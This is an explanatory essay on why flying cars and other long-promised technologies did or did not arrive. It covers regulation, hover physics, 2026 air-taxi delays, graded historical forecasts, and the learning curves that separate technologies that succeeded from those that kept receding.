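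Robert Fulton's Airphibian, also from 1946, was an airplane whose pilot could leave the wings, tail and propeller at the airfield and drive the rest away. Fulton built four. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, then the regulator of American aviation, certified the design in December 1950, but it never went into production. The engineer J. Storrs Hall, quoted in an anonymous reader's review of his book on flying cars (Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*), says Fulton's backers withdrew because of the "seemingly endless expense of meeting government production standards".

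Moulton Taylor came closest with the Aerocar, which first flew in December 1949. One person could fold its wings in five minutes and tow them behind the car. It cruised at about 100 miles an hour in the air and 55 to 60 on the road. Taylor did not receive his certificate until December 1956. The manufacturer Ling-Temco-Vought later agreed to mass-produce the Aerocar if he could collect 500 orders, but he found only about half that many buyers and built six.

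Price helps explain why flying cars did not become ordinary transport. In 1951 an Aerocar cost $12,000, while the cheapest light plane cost about $5,000. A buyer could have had that plane and an ordinary new car for roughly $7,000 in total, and the plane would have flown better and the car driven better than the Aerocar.

More recent promises did come with dates. In 2014 the Slovak company AeroMobil said it would announce the first flying roadster in 2017, and the Dutch company PAL-V planned to launch its Liberty in 2020. The US military's research agency, DARPA, started a program in 2009 to develop a four-person flying vehicle by 2015 but canceled it in 2013. Another Slovak design, the AirCar, received an airworthiness certificate in 2022, but none of these vehicles has reached mass production.

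### Why so few people wanted one

A flying car has to be light enough to fly, which makes it fragile, but it also has to survive potholes, parking bumps and crashes. A dent that a driver would ignore on the road may make it unsafe to fly. Stricter rules for road vehicles in the late 1960s made the problem worse by requiring equipment that added weight, and Taylor gave up work on the Aerocar around then.

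These designs also needed a runway, so the owner of an Aerocar had to drive to one airfield and land at another, just like the owner of a plane. The main advantage was having a car at the far end, and renting one there was much cheaper.

Flying also takes more skill than driving. An American private pilot needs at least 40 hours of flight training, and most take longer. The basic license doesn't allow flying in cloud, so a commuter would have to drive on bad days. Private flying in the United States has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, while driving has about one per two or three million hours. Planes cover more ground in an hour, which narrows the gap per mile but doesn't close it. Automation could eventually reduce the skill needed and make flying safer, but Fulton and Taylor didn't have it.

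### The power needed to hover

Vertical takeoff removes the need for a runway, but it takes a great deal of power. A hovering craft stays up by pushing air down. If its rotors sweep an area A and draw air of density ρ through at speed v, a mass ρAv passes through each second. The air goes on accelerating below the rotors until it reaches 2v. Thrust is the mass per second multiplied by the speed it gains, so T = 2ρAv². The power is the thrust multiplied by the speed of the air at the rotors, or Tv. Solving the thrust equation for v and substituting gives

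P = T^1.5 / √(2ρA).

A craft with a mass of 1,000 kilograms needs about 9,810 newtons of thrust to hover. Air at sea level has a density of about 1.225 kilograms per cubic meter. With 10 square meters of rotor, the craft must push air down through the rotor at 20 meters per second, which takes at least 196 kilowatts even if the rotor is perfect. Real rotors are perhaps 70 percent efficient, which raises the figure to 280 kilowatts.

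By comparison, a typical 1,500-kilogram car at 110 kilometers an hour needs about 11 kilowatts to push the air aside and 4.5 to keep its tires rolling, roughly 16 in total. Even with perfect rotors, the flying craft needs twelve times as much power to hover as the heavier car needs at highway speed. With real rotors, two minutes of hovering would use enough energy to drive the car about 65 kilometers.

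Larger rotors need less power, but the rotor area has to quadruple to halve it. A rotor nearly 8 meters across, like that of a small helicopter, would bring the ideal figure down to about 92 kilowatts, but it would be much too wide for a street. Small rotors also have to push air down faster. In the example, the air below them reaches 40 meters per second, which is faster than the wind in a weak hurricane. Rotors are noisy too. A flying car that hovers therefore needs a clear landing site and neighbors who tolerate the noise, and most people have neither where they live.

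Wings greatly reduce the power needed for forward flight. If its lift were ten times its drag, the same craft would need about 49 kilowatts at 180 kilometers an hour and would use roughly twice as much energy per kilometer as the car. That would be affordable for many trips. But the craft still needs engines or batteries powerful enough for takeoff and landing, which make it heavier and more expensive.

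### Hall's case against the regulators

Hall thinks that flying cars were feasible all along and that society stopped them. In his summary of his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he sees "no technological or economic reason" why people don't have them already. He argues that helicopters were perfectly adequate flying cars, and by 1933 the company Pitcairn had an autogyro (an aircraft with an unpowered, free-spinning rotor) that could land almost vertically, fold its blades and drive home.

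Part of Hall's argument is about demand. The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, a favorable review of his book, explains that the main benefit would come from trips people don't make today because they take too long. Hall cites research showing that people in all societies travel for about an hour a day. If they could go twice as far in that hour, they could reach four times the area, and so many more jobs, friends and shops.

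Hall blames regulation for much of the failure. In the passages Astral Codex Ten quotes from his book, Taylor was still negotiating with Ford in 1975 when two federal agencies turned against the Aerocar. Taylor said they feared that everybody would have one and that they couldn't handle the traffic. Derek Sivers's notes on the book include Hall's claim that flying cars would exist today if aircraft rules had stayed as they were in 1930. Hall adds that the family car would never have arrived if people had sued Ford every time someone drove a Model T into a ditch.

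Lawsuits damaged the makers of small planes. American companies built about 18,000 private and business aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. That year Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Production rose to about 2,800 by 2000, so the lawsuits were probably part of the problem, but most of the lost output never came back. The change in law is only a partial test of the lawsuits' effect, because companies remained liable for newer planes.

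Hall's broadest explanation is that a long trend of growth in energy per person ended in the 1970s. For nearly two centuries, he writes, the energy available to each American had grown by about 2 percent a year, a trend he calls the Henry Adams Curve after the historian who described it. If it had continued from 1977, each American would now have about 2.6 times as much energy. The predictions of the 1950s and 1960s assumed that it would continue. Hall blames a cultural turn against energy and technology for ending it, and he thinks computing kept advancing because it didn't need much energy.

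### Physics, cost and demand

Seliger's (2020) review of *Where Is My Flying Car?* gives a simpler explanation than the book does, which is that flying is hard, uses a lot of energy and is catastrophic when it goes wrong. The history mostly supports this. Convair abandoned its car in the 1940s, and Taylor failed to find 500 buyers. Both failures came before the wave of lawsuits and while energy use was still growing quickly, so the end of the Henry Adams Curve can't explain them.

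Regulation is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because Hall thinks aircraft rules were already too strict by 1950. Fulton's experience is good evidence that certification was expensive. But the rules existed partly because airplanes killed people, and cheaper certification would not have removed the need for a runway or made the Aerocar drive like a normal car.

Hall himself also concedes several difficulties. He answers "at least a qualified yes" to whether a flying car would be worth its cost, given the right designs. He learned to fly an airplane and a gyroplane while researching the question, but he didn't buy a helicopter because helicopters are too expensive. He describes redesigning air traffic control as a bigger challenge than designing the vehicle. The United States has about 200,000 airplanes and close to 300 million cars, so if only 1 percent of those cars could fly, they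 would outnumber the airplanes fifteen to one.

The main uncertainty is how far the price would have fallen if manufacturers had been free to build flying cars in large numbers. Lighter regulation might well have produced thousands more of them, and better ones. It seems much less likely to have made them ordinary transport, since buyers would still have needed training, good weather and somewhere to land.

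### Air taxis in late 2026

Most of the money for flying cars now goes to electric vertical takeoff and landing aircraft (eVTOLs). Hovering uses a lot of energy, so many eVTOLs take off on several electric rotors and then fly on wings, which limits hovering to a minute or two at each end of the flight. Their developers mostly plan to run them as taxis, so that passengers don't have to buy an aircraft or learn to fly one.

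No eVTOL in the United States yet has a type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of a design for routine commercial use. The Californian company Joby Aviation is probably the furthest along. In November 2025, it predicted in *Joby Begins Power-On Testing of First Conforming Aircraft* (2025) that certification flight tests would begin in 2026. In July the company was still promising commercial flights by the end of the year, according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End*. In November it moved them to 2027. Ryan (2026) reports in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* that the company now expects to spend the first half of that year training the agency's pilots and running more tests of its own before the certification flights.

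Archer Aviation has permission for piloted demonstration flights in Los Angeles, but only from a runway. As of early November, it had not made a piloted flight in which its Midnight aircraft switched from vertical to winged flight. It aimed to do so by the end of the year. Its chief executive, Adam Goldstein, plans to be the first passenger in 2027.

Dubai may get an air taxi service first. Browning (2026) reports in *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service* that both landing sites for a route between the airport and Dubai Marina now have approval. A flight should take less than 10 minutes, compared with about 35 by road. The aircraft still needs approval, and the operator of the sites is targeting 2027 for commercial flights.

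In China, EHang has gone further with certification than any of these companies. Its EH216-S, a two-seater that flies without a pilot, has approvals for its design, production, airworthiness and operation, but the company can't yet sell tickets to the public. In August, 吴 (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, a report in a Chinese business newspaper, explained that regulators had become more cautious after a serious accident in June involving a different kind of aircraft, a light one with a pilot. EHang withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. Moran (2026), in *The flying taxi has been "five years away"*, wrote in July that tickets for sightseeing flights on such aircraft were already on sale in two Chinese cities, but the newspaper's reporter visited EHang's site in Hefei that month and found it still in trial operation.

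EHang's delay is good evidence for Hall's argument. The company has made nearly 100,000 flights with this family of aircraft, but an accident involving someone else's plane has held up its business. Its founder, Hu Huazhi, insists that neither demand nor the technology caused the delay. But without ticket sales, there is little evidence of how many people would pay to fly or how often they would return.

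Some European developers ran out of money before they could find out whether flying cars would work as ordinary transport. Volocopter, a German company that had hoped to carry passengers at the 2024 Paris Olympics, filed for insolvency that December. Lilium, also German, had raised more than $1 billion but filed for insolvency in late 2024, and again in February 2025 after a rescue failed.

Launch dates for air taxis have slipped, but more slowly than the fusion joke would suggest. In 2017 the ride-hailing company Uber planned to carry paying passengers by air in 2023. Joby took over Uber's air taxi division in 2020 and now expects to start in 2027. The date has moved four years in about nine and a half, or roughly 0.4 years per year, whereas the date for a technology that is always twenty years away moves one year per year.

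### Is an air taxi the flying car people were promised?

The family in *The Jetsons*, the 1962 cartoon set a century later, owned their flying car and used it for everyday trips. An air taxi can't drive on roads and carries passengers only between fixed sites, so they still have to get to the first site and travel on from the second. If walking, boarding and leaving take 20 minutes in total, the Dubai route saves 5 minutes instead of 25.

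This is closer to a helicopter shuttle than to a flying car. New York Airways began carrying passengers by helicopter between the city's airports in 1953 and later flew from a Manhattan rooftop, before fatal accidents and high costs helped put it out of business in 1979. Electric aircraft should be quieter and may be cheaper to run, which could make the idea work this time.

Air taxis would still carry few people. The Dubai Marina site can handle up to 84,000 passengers a year, or about 230 a day. A single highway lane can carry 2,000 cars an hour, so it can move 230 people in about seven minutes, even with only one person in each car. A city could add more sites, but each one needs land, clear approaches and neighbors who accept the noise. Driverless taxis, which already carry paying passengers in several cities, can stop at almost any curb.

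How late the flying car is depends on the milestone. A car that could fly arrived in 1937, and a certified one in 1950. A flying car for ordinary families has not arrived, and nobody has a credible date for it. Fusion could follow the same path if a plant works but its electricity costs too much. People who compare AI with the flying car are therefore making a different prediction from those who compare it with fusion. They could accept that machines will match human abilities and still expect that most people won't find them worth the price.

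## Which long-promised technologies did arrive?

Skeptics cite fusion power and flying cars because people are still waiting for them. People now use powered flight, mRNA vaccines, solar power and driverless taxis, which also seemed for years as if they would never succeed.

For each technology, the table compares one dated forecast with what happened. If the forecast wait was R years and the actual wait was W years, a steady slip rate of 1 − R/W would account for the difference. The rate is negative when the technology arrived early.

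| Milestone | Forecast | Predicted date | Actual date | Implied slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First powered flight | Wilbur Wright, 1901 | about 1951 | 1903 | −24 |
| Fully tested Covid-19 vaccine | Anthony Fauci, March 2020 | March to September 2021 | December 2020 | −0.3 to −1 |
| 244 gigawatts of solar panels | International Energy Agency, 2009 | 2030 | 2016 | −2 |
| Public rides with no driver | Sergey Brin, 2012 | 2017 | 2020 | 0.4 |

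Three of the four technologies arrived sooner than forecast, but that result depends mostly on which forecasts the table includes. More optimistic people had made promises about some of the same technologies much earlier, and they were badly wrong.

### Powered flight

The best-known forecast about flight is far more pessimistic than Wilbur Wright's. On 7 October 1903, a piloted airplane built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, crashed into the Potomac River. Two days later, and 69 days before the Wright brothers flew, the New York Times mocked it in an editorial. The Experimental Aircraft Association's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* quotes the editorial's reasoning. A bird might need a thousand years to turn rudimentary wings into working ones, or ten thousand if it started with none, so mathematicians and mechanics might need one to ten million years to build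 a flying machine.

Langley's machine crashed a second time on 8 December, and the pilot again narrowly escaped drowning, according to American Heritage's *The First To Fly* (2024). The Times then advised Langley to stop wasting his time and money. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) notes that the Wrights flew one week after that editorial.

The editorial makes a good story but is poor evidence, because its writer was joking about an accident and knew nothing of the Wright brothers' work. Wilbur Wright's own mistaken forecast is more interesting, since he understood the problem better than almost anyone alive. In 1908 he recalled telling his brother in 1901, after a discouraging season of glider tests, that people would not fly for fifty years, though the two of them flew only two years later.

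Others had been too optimistic. In 1843 the English engineer William Henson and his partners promoted an Aerial Transit Company, which was to carry passengers in a steam-powered airplane. The airplane never flew. The first scheduled airline to use airplanes began service in Florida in 1914, 71 years later, and lasted about four months.

Even the Wrights' success was gradual. Their best flight in December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. By October 1905 they had a machine that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, but they did not fly in public until 1908, according to American Heritage.

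### mRNA vaccines

A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a piece of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognize it. In 1990 researchers in Wisconsin injected mRNA into mice and found that the muscle made the protein the mRNA encoded. In 1993 a French team tested an mRNA flu vaccine in mice. But mRNA breaks down quickly, and it also caused inflammation. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman largely solved the inflammation problem in 2005 by altering one of mRNA's building blocks. At the end of 2019, nearly thirty years after the Wisconsin experiment, no regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine for people.

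In early March 2020 Anthony Fauci, who led the US government's infectious disease institute, said that a Covid-19 vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. Many specialists thought this far too optimistic, because the fastest vaccine until then, for mumps, had taken about four years. Britain authorized the mRNA vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, nine months after Fauci's forecast. He was forecasting a vaccine of any kind, so his error is little evidence of how predictable mRNA vaccines were. The thirty years without an mRNA product are better evidence, because almost nothing in them indicated how fast the last year would go.

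By contrast, no AIDS vaccine candidate has worked well enough for approval. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Testing began in 1987, roughly a year late. Her forecast was quite good for the milestone she named, but most people remember it as one of the worst in medicine.

### Solar power

Solar power at first fell short of expectations but later exceeded them. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter set a goal of getting 20 percent of American energy from the sun by 2000. Although he counted hydropower and wood as solar energy, all renewable sources together supplied only about 6 percent in 2000, and almost none of that came from solar panels.

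Official forecasters then made the opposite mistake and underestimated solar power. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, mostly of rich countries, projected that the world's solar capacity would grow from about 23 gigawatts to 244 gigawatts by 2030. Capacity passed that figure in 2016. The agency repeatedly predicted in its annual reports that yearly installations would level off, but they kept growing. By the end of 2024 total capacity was above 2,000 gigawatts, although solar power supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity that year.

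The agency says in its defense that it was describing what would happen if governments kept their existing policies, but governments changed them. That is fair, but many readers used the projections as forecasts, and the projections were too low for more than a decade.

Solar power shows that adjusting a forecast for past delays can make it less accurate. In 2009, a skeptic could have cited thirty years of broken solar promises and added ten or twenty years to the agency's date, which was already 14 years too late.

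### Driverless taxis

In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to experience the company's self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing fleets by 2021, and the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft expected self-driving cars to provide most of its rides by the same year. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

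None of this happened on time. Argo AI, the developer that Ford had backed, shut down in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi service, Cruise, in 2024, a year after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened fully driverless rides to the public in a few suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, about three years later than Brin had suggested. The implied slip rate of 0.4 is about the same as for air taxis, which don't yet carry passengers.

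In 2026 Waymo's cars were giving roughly half a million rides a week. That is a real business, but Uber provided about 500 times as many in 2025, more than 250 million trips a week worldwide. Lyft's forecast that most rides would be driverless is five years late, and nothing suggests that it will come true soon.

Waymo's cars seem to crash much less than people do. In September the company claimed they had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

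That is the company's own analysis, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, according to WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026). Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Austin seems to have been an exception, judging by Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). The data are also a problem because crash records for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than those for human drivers, as Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*.

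California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November despite their low crash rate, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. In one, three cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing collided in the construction zone. To return to freeways, the company has to prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

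Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Safety problems had stopped its California freeway rides for the second time in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that freeway rides had been available in only five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, while Potter and Paoletto put the number of operating areas at 15. The cars are still running on city streets.

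Driverless taxis arrived late, do part of the job, and operate in a small number of cities. Predictions in the 2010s mostly assumed that a car able to drive itself in one city would soon be able to do so anywhere. Waymo has instead expanded city by city, with closed-course trials and phased testing before it opens in each new one. Human-level AI might also arrive unevenly, and people could then argue for years about whether it had arrived at all.

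### A hundred forecasts from 1967

These four cases can't show how often promised technologies arrive, because they were chosen from those that did. Estimating that rate requires a list of promised technologies written before anyone knew which would arrive.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel grade these predictions.

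In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) explains that eight experts independently scored each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, and a 3 one that might still happen. A 4 meant the forecast was simply wrong, and a 5 meant "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower. This is a fairly strict test. A forecast with six 2s and two 3s would average 2.25 and fail, although three quarters of the panel thought it had come true.

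About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to the home. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The futurist Andy Hines, a former colleague of Albright's, later reviewed the same 100 forecasts and found that 49 percent had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 percent were close.

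Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than about half in any other field. He attributes the higher accuracy to steady trends in cost and capability that people could already see in 1967.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. This is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser thinks they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true. His evidence is that they described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one equal a probability of 83 percent, so they must have thought everything on the main list was more likely than that. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question are right 70 to 80 percent of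 the time.

### Three science fiction writers

A larger set of predictions comes from Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky says he chose them because they were famous for entertaining fiction, not for having been right. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions in their nonfiction.

Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and extracted every prediction it could find. Its graders marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated how far it departed from the conventional wisdom of the time. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead, and its percentages exclude the ambiguous ones.

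| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct | Share correct, technology only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% |

Together they were right 44 percent of the time, almost the same rate as Kahn and Wiener. Clarke made most of the predictions, though, so this is largely his score. Counting every ambiguous prediction as wrong would lower the figure to 37 percent, and counting them all as right would raise it to 52 percent.

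Some of the predictions are impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. In 1960 Clarke thought that factories running on cheap fusion power might be extracting metals from the sea before the end of the century. Both writers predicted communications well, but each also made the kind of mistake that gave fusion and flying cars their reputation for always being twenty years away.

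These hit rates differ from arrival rates because they also count correct predictions that something would *not* happen. Asimov got credit for saying that no people would have landed on Mars by 2014, and Heinlein for ruling out time travel. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 18 predictions were difficult, about technology, clearly dated and clearly right or wrong, and 11 of those were right.

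Karnofsky concludes that the three did about as well as a reasonably thoughtful person would. He has an interest in that conclusion, since he argues that AI could make this the most important century in history and wants people to take long-range forecasts seriously. But he also reports worse results for Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. Graders found about as many false as true among those for 2009, and almost three times as many false as true among those for 2019.

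### The trouble with grading old forecasts

Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organization that Karnofsky co-led, is much more doubtful that anyone can learn from such records. He searched for past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it is hard to learn much of value from them.

Much of the difficulty in judging these forecasts comes from vague wording. One 1964 forecast was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet might qualify, but the date then depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Another forecast from that year was that automation would have reached "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether this would include a machine that could only do well on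 IQ tests, or one that could beat people at chess. A generous grader and a strict one could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a forecast came true. That may explain part of the gap between Kurzweil's results and his own assessment, which Hines gives as 78 percent exactly right.

Even a clear forecast is hard to judge without knowing how difficult it was. Being right half the time takes great skill when predicting wild inventions but none when predicting coin tosses. Judging the difficulty of the 1967 list would require knowing what ordinary educated people expected at the time, or what a simple extrapolation of the trend would have predicted, and nobody recorded either. Most forecasters also didn't state how confident they were, and they had little reason to be careful because nobody planned to check their forecasts.

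### How many arrive late, on time or never?

Hines's count is the best available breakdown, though it is rough. About half of the 1967 innovations arrived on time, and about half of the 51 that didn't were close. Some of those 51 have arrived since. Kahn and Wiener's list includes reusable rocket boosters for cheaper launches, and SpaceX reflew one for the first time in 2017. It also includes individual flying platforms, which are still missing. The scores stop at 2000, so it is unclear how many of the other misses were only late and how many will never arrive.

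The sample is weak for this purpose. It consists of one think tank's list and three writers, all from the mid-twentieth century and all sharing that period's enthusiasm for space and atomic energy. It counts minor improvements and revolutionary technologies equally. Kahn and Wiener also chose innovations they thought likely, so their results may overstate the prospects of technologies already known for repeated delays.

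The 80 percent success rate for computing forecasts does not directly apply to AI. The best-rated forecasts concerned the spread of machines that already worked in 1967, when no machine had anything like human-level intelligence. Kahn and Wiener noticed the difference and put "true" artificial intelligence on their list of less likely innovations, along with practical fusion power, and neither arrived by 2000.

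## What separated the technologies that arrived from those that kept receding?

Airplanes, mRNA vaccines, solar panels and driverless taxis eventually arrived, while fusion power and flying cars for ordinary families have not. Seven conditions seem to account for much of the difference. A technology benefits when unfinished versions sell, trials are cheap and quick, units are small enough to make in large numbers, costs fall steadily, funding survives setbacks, nothing cheaper does the same job, and existing laws and infrastructure let people use it. These conditions all have exceptions, and they overlap, since a small product is usually cheap to test and one that sells early usually gets cheaper.

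### Early sales and quick trials

A developer who can sell an unfinished version of a technology earns money and learns what goes wrong in use. Solar cells had this advantage from the start. Their first practical use was on the Vanguard I satellite in 1958, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). Two years earlier, a watt of solar capacity had cost about $1,900 in 2013 money. A satellite needs little power and can't carry years' worth of fuel, so its builders would pay that much. Solar cells later spread to calculators, remote telephone relays and off-grid houses as the price fell far enough for each.

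Fusion has no such series of customers, because a reactor with a gain of 0.6 produces no electricity to sell. Fusion companies can sell some of the parts they develop, and the German economic research institute DIW has observed them specializing in niches such as magnets and lasers. Selling magnets brings in money but teaches a company little about breeding tritium.

mRNA vaccines are the main exception. No company sold one before the pandemic, and then hundreds of millions of people received them within about a year.

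Cheap trials matter because most early designs are wrong. After a poor season in 1901, the Wright brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 wing shapes over a couple of months. In autumn 1902 they made several hundred glides. Their whole effort cost about $1,000, while Langley spent $50,000 from the War Department on a machine he tested only twice.

Engineers can't improve a power station through quick, repeated tests. Abhishek Malhotra, who studies energy technology at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, told the journalist David Roberts in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* that engineers discover many of a nuclear plant's problems only after building it, and apply the lessons to the next generation. If a design needed fifty rounds of correction, each depending on the last, the work would take less than two months at one wind-tunnel test a day, but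 300 years if every round required a new plant that took six years to build.

Engineers avoid some of this by modeling the plant on a computer and testing its parts separately. But complex technologies are extremely hard to simulate or test in a laboratory, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020), so improvement depends largely on data from working plants.

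The National Ignition Facility fired only a few shots a day and still reached ignition, although ten years late, so a technology can succeed even when its trials are slow. Cheaper trials don't guarantee success. Taylor could build and fly an Aerocar for a tiny fraction of the price of a fusion experiment, but he couldn't find 500 buyers.

### Why repetition lowers cost

Costs usually fall as manufacturers gain experience. The experience curve, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft factories, gives the cost of the nth unit as

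C(n) = C₁ × n^(−b),

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit, n is cumulative output, and b measures how quickly the cost falls. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling, is therefore

L = 1 − 2^(−b).

A b of 0.32 gives a learning rate L of 20 percent, and a b of 0.074 gives 5 percent. The difference compounds with each doubling of cumulative production. Cutting the cost tenfold takes d doublings, where (1 − L)^d = 0.1.

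| Learning rate | Doublings for a tenfold cost cut | Growth in cumulative output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.3 | about 1,300-fold |
| 10% | 21.9 | about 3.8 million-fold |
| 5% | 44.9 | about 33 trillion-fold |

Even at the higher learning rate, making fusion plants ten times cheaper would take 1,300 of them, about three times the number of nuclear reactors now operating in the world. A factory can make 1,300 solar panels in a morning. At a 5 percent learning rate, no large power plant will ever get ten times cheaper through experience alone.

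### Small units and simple designs

The arithmetic favors products that people buy by the million. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) checks this against the record by comparing energy technologies whose units cost from a few dollars to billions. It calls the small, cheap and repeatable ones "granular" and the large ones "lumpy".

Granular technologies took less time to grow from 1 to 50 percent of their market and had higher learning rates. They were also safer investments. In records of 350 electricity projects, the risk of cost overruns rose with size for hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants but fell for solar and wind farms, which builders enlarge by installing more copies of a standard unit.

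Size is still a weak guide. Unit cost accounts for only 22 percent of the variation in how fast technologies spread, and unit size for 33 percent of the variation in learning rates. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. Cars are fairly small but spread slowly because roads and social habits had to change with them. Nuclear plants became more expensive with experience (a negative learning rate), yet nuclear power spread because governments strongly supported it. Some large technologies, such as long-haul flights, have no small equivalent.

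Large units can also get cheaper by becoming larger. Bigger plants explain almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. Solar panels got cheaper in a similar way, with bigger factories explaining over a third of the fall in module costs between 2001 and 2012. A learning rate calculated from prices and output includes these effects of scale, so it doesn't measure learning alone.

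In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) reviewed published learning rates for a dozen low-carbon technologies and sorted the technologies by design complexity and need for customization rather than by size. Each feature has three levels, which makes a grid of nine squares. Solar panels are in the simple, standardized corner, and nuclear plants are in the complex, customized one.

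Complexity here depends on how closely the parts are linked as well as how many there are. Tobias Schmidt, of the Swiss university ETH Zurich, suggested to Roberts a test of replacing one component and seeing how many others have to change. A phone can take a bigger battery of the same voltage without other changes, but a wind turbine with longer blades will eventually fall apart unless its designers also change the rest. Customization also slows learning, because what engineers learn at one site may be useless at the next. A solar panel looks much the same in India and Switzerland, but the design of a power station that burns plant waste depends on the local waste.

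A simple product leaves its designers little to improve. Schmidt attributes most of the savings in solar to manufacturing. Making a module takes hundreds of steps, and manufacturers learned to slice silicon thinner and waste less of it. A stone axe takes perhaps five steps, so even a robot could not make it much cheaper. He told Roberts that his unpublished work also suggested that fast learning requires a fairly complicated manufacturing process.

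A technology can also become more standardized over time. Early wind turbines varied widely from place to place, but manufacturers gradually settled on standard models with small local changes. Supporters of small modular nuclear reactors hope to do the same for fission.

The grid's weakness is that there is no agreed way to measure either feature. Malhotra and Schmidt acknowledge this and ask other researchers to classify technologies in a systematic, replicable way. Until someone does, a rater who already knows that solar panels became cheap may find it easy to call them simple.

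### How steady are cost trends?

Investors will wait longer for a technology whose cost is falling if they believe the trend will last. Farmer and Lafond tested how reliably such trends predict future costs. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. At each point in a record, they used the average rate of change over the previous five years to forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

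Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by the technology's usual amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of changes, is proportional to

τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With five years of data, the expression equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for a forecast twenty years ahead, so the typical error is about nine times as large. Actual errors grew at close to this rate. They were larger than the simplest version of the model predicts, but they fit well with a version in which each shock partly carries over into the next year.

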